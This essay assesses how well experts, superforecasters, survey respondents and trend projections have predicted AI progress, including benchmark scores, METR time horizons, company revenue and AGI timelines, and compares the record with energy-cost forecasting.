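Surveyed experts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Large revisions are reasonable after surprising news, but a planner who had treated the 2022 median of 2060 as settled would have lost more than a third of the expected preparation time.

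### Milestones that arrived early or late

The surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones, many of which have outcomes. When Alexander graded them in 2023, the 2016 panel's forecasts looked excellent. The panel was too early on six milestones and too late on six, and only one result fell outside its 90% range. It had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year the judges decided it could.

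The 2022 panel did much worse on the same list. Nine milestones arrived before its median dates and none arrived after. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. ChatGPT achieved five of the nine about three months after the survey, and the panel had expected those five to take between four and ten years. The panel also gave future dates for things AI had already done. For example, it expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten leading professionals in 2019.

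The score of nine to none exaggerates the bias. The earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024, so when Alexander graded it in 2023, no milestone could yet have been later than its median date. The eight results outside the 90% range are better evidence, because a panel with accurate ranges would rarely have so many.

Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a moderately difficult task, regardless of when they are asked. If they always say "in six years" and the milestone arrives six years after the first survey, their first forecast will look prescient, but they will still be saying "in six years" when it arrives. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. With no news, respondents who kept to a fixed date wouldn't have moved it at all, while respondents who always said "in six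 years" would have moved it by six years.

The panel's largest revisions were in mathematics. In 2016 it expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in 2051. By 2022 it had moved those dates to 2037 and 2027. Even the revised date for theorems now looks too late. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, AI agents have found proofs or counterexamples, verified by proof-checking software, for more than a dozen open questions. The milestone required only the proofs, not the papers, which some mathematicians doubt the agents could write unaided.

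### Panels with a score

Since 2022, forecasters have answered more precise questions about AI. One question, from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, was whether AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three standard benchmarks.

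A different group did much better over one year. At the end of 2024, 421 people, most with some experience in AI, answered a survey about the following year. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts and the results. The last column below shows the expected gain divided by the actual gain.

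| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain as a share of the actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

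The reasons respondents gave help explain the largest miss, which was on Cybench. Some relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these might attract scrutiny. That expectation was plausible, but it made the forecast worse.

The group had less success with questions other than test scores. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The group's median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These three forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time,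 though three questions are too few to say much about skill.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

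The experts were probably too cautious, but this apparent five-year error doesn't show that AI had already made all the progress they expected by 2030. A reader commenting on the report noted that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would still solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question also used the best score of any model. If four equally capable models each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would reach that score 18% of the time.

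### A trend projected from the same date

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longest 80% time horizon, for which a trend was already available. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

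A plain trend projection needs only the 1.5-hour record and a doubling time. METR's three doubling times from January describe the 50% horizon, but its trends at 80% were similar. There are 255 days from 20 April to the end of the year, so the projection is

horizon = 1.5 hours × 2^(255 ÷ doubling time in days)

| Forecast | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Date it reaches 3.1 hours | Date it reaches 8 hours |
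|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019, doubling every 196 days | 3.7 hours | November 2026 | August 2027 |
| Trend since 2023, doubling every 131 days | 5.8 hours | September 2026 | March 2027 |
| Trend since 2024, doubling every 89 days | 10.9 hours | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours | | 2030 |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | | 2028 |

The median expert's 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of 216 days, longer than in any of METR's trends. All three projections gave an earlier date for the 3.1-hour mark than the experts' figure implies, but even the earliest was more than two months too late. Part of the gap comes from counting from 20 April, when the model that set the record already existed.

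The experts' longer-range answers were further from the trend. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 would mean a doubling every 2.4 to 3.2 years, so the median answers imply that progress would suddenly become four or five times slower. A few experts may have had a reason to expect this, such as a shortage of computing power. But the median answers to different questions can come from different people, so possibly no expert held this exact view.

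Results from the autumn favour the faster trends, although METR had by then moved to longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a 50% horizon of about a working week (40 hours). In the spring, the longest 50% horizon was about 12 hours, eight times the longest 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for Astra, its 80% horizon is around five hours. It would fall below the experts' figure of 3.4 hours only if the ratio were about twelve or more.

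A trend did no better than people on some other AI questions. The table combines the cases in which both forecast the same thing.

| Question | People | Trend or model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, around the end of 2025 | 88% (survey median) | 87% (Pimpale and colleagues) | 80.9% |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion (survey median) | $13 to 19 billion | $30.4 billion |
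| Longest 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours (Cotra) | Just under 20 hours (trend since 2019) | About 40 hours by September, on new tasks |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.7 to 10.9 hours | At least 3.1 hours by May |

The revenue projection multiplies actual revenue at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, by the two- to threefold yearly growth that many respondents assumed. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. On SWE-bench, people's and the model's forecasts were off by almost the same amount, perhaps because faulty tests kept the achievable score below both forecasts.

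### One expert, a panel and superforecasters

A planner who asks a single expert sees only part of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a white paper, attributes about half the variation in expert forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. When the two sources have equal variance, the standard deviation for the whole panel is √2, or about 1.41, times that of a typical member. One expert's range will then be about 30% narrower than the panel's combined range, even if that expert is honest about what they don't know.

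Averaging also reduces error, by an amount that depends on how much the members disagree:

(average forecast − outcome)² = average of (forecast − outcome)² − average of (forecast − average forecast)²

Suppose three experts forecast time horizons of 2, 3 and 4 hours. If the outcome is 3 hours, their errors cancel and the average forecast is right. If the outcome is 6 hours, the experts' squared errors average 9.7 and the squared error of their average forecast is 9, so averaging hardly helps. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between experts but not the error they share, and expert panels on AI have mostly erred in the same direction.

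The evidence is mixed on whether superforecasters notice AI trends that specialists overlook. Their forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad were less accurate than the experts'. In late 2025 the two groups usually gave similar forecasts, and when they disagreed, the superforecasters tended to expect less progress. By the following spring, the superforecasters expected AI to complete 8-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

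Crowds on Metaculus, which gives more weight to forecasters who have been more accurate in the past, have a longer track record. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The crowd beat Laplace's rule of succession, a very crude model, by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. The advantage may have been smaller on AI simply because those questions were harder.

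### What experts add

Experts are often the only source for a technology that has not yet produced any data, but asking them directly for a future cost may still be the wrong approach. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method, published by Sievert and colleagues in 2024, in which experts instead rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. The researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for existing technologies with similar ratings, and use that range of rates in a cost curve. For example, a factory-made panel would get a faster rate of cost decline than a plant that engineers redesign for every site.

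When Sievert and colleagues applied this method to solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to make heat), the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. However, wide ranges overlap easily, and all three technologies already had known histories. Still, it makes sense to have experts judge features they can see today and use a model to turn those judgements into a forecast.

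Experts also have to choose which trend to use, because the formula doesn't determine it. METR's three doubling times give answers between 3.7 and 10.9 hours for the same date. Cotra put her forecast for the 50% horizon about four hours above the trend since 2019. If the outcome was 40 hours, her adjustment was in the right direction but only a fifth as large as it needed to be.

One way to measure an expert's contribution is to record the trend forecast first, then the expert's change to it, and check whether such changes tend to bring forecasts closer to the outcome. Without the trend forecast, nobody can tell whether an expert foresaw a break in the trend or ignored the trend. The people who expected security scores to go unpublished wrongly thought they had spotted a break.

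Judging how benchmarks relate to real work may be the most valuable thing experts contribute, and it is the hardest to score. Epoch AI points out that Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades, disagree largely about this relationship. Two people can therefore forecast the same test score and draw different conclusions from it. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a year of good benchmark forecasts gives a planner little reason to prefer either group's date.

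### Does the energy result apply to AI?

Some of the pattern in energy forecasting also appears in AI. In both fields, people were usually too cautious, and simple trends did at least as well as they did on most of the questions with a clear record. The trends often underestimated progress too, and sudden accelerations explain many of the misses in both fields. The AI results count for less than their number suggests because the mathematics, programming and time-horizon results all reflect the same few years of unusually fast progress, just as one wave of climate policy affected several energy technologies at once.

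The choice of questions may also make forecasters seem more cautious than they are. Organisers like to ask about benchmarks on which AI has just begun to improve, and scores on those are the most likely to rise quickly. A fair sample would include benchmarks on which AI made no progress for years.

Other parts of the energy comparison have no equivalent in AI. Solar module prices have been recorded in the same unit for decades, so modellers can estimate how wrong a ten-year forecast is likely to be. METR changed its tasks twice in 2026 alone, and its modern series covers only a few years. The energy models had their clearest advantage over experts in how often their forecast ranges contained the actual outcome, but no one has made that comparison for AI trend models over many independent cases.

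Forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet because there is no outcome to compare them with. The institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if so. Together, these imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and even odds only in the late 2050s. Several models give dates in the 2030s, but for differently defined events, and they don't agree with one another when their inputs change. Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about spending and algorithmic progress, as *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* showed for the Direct Approach. Forecasters can check those expectations every year without waiting for AGI.
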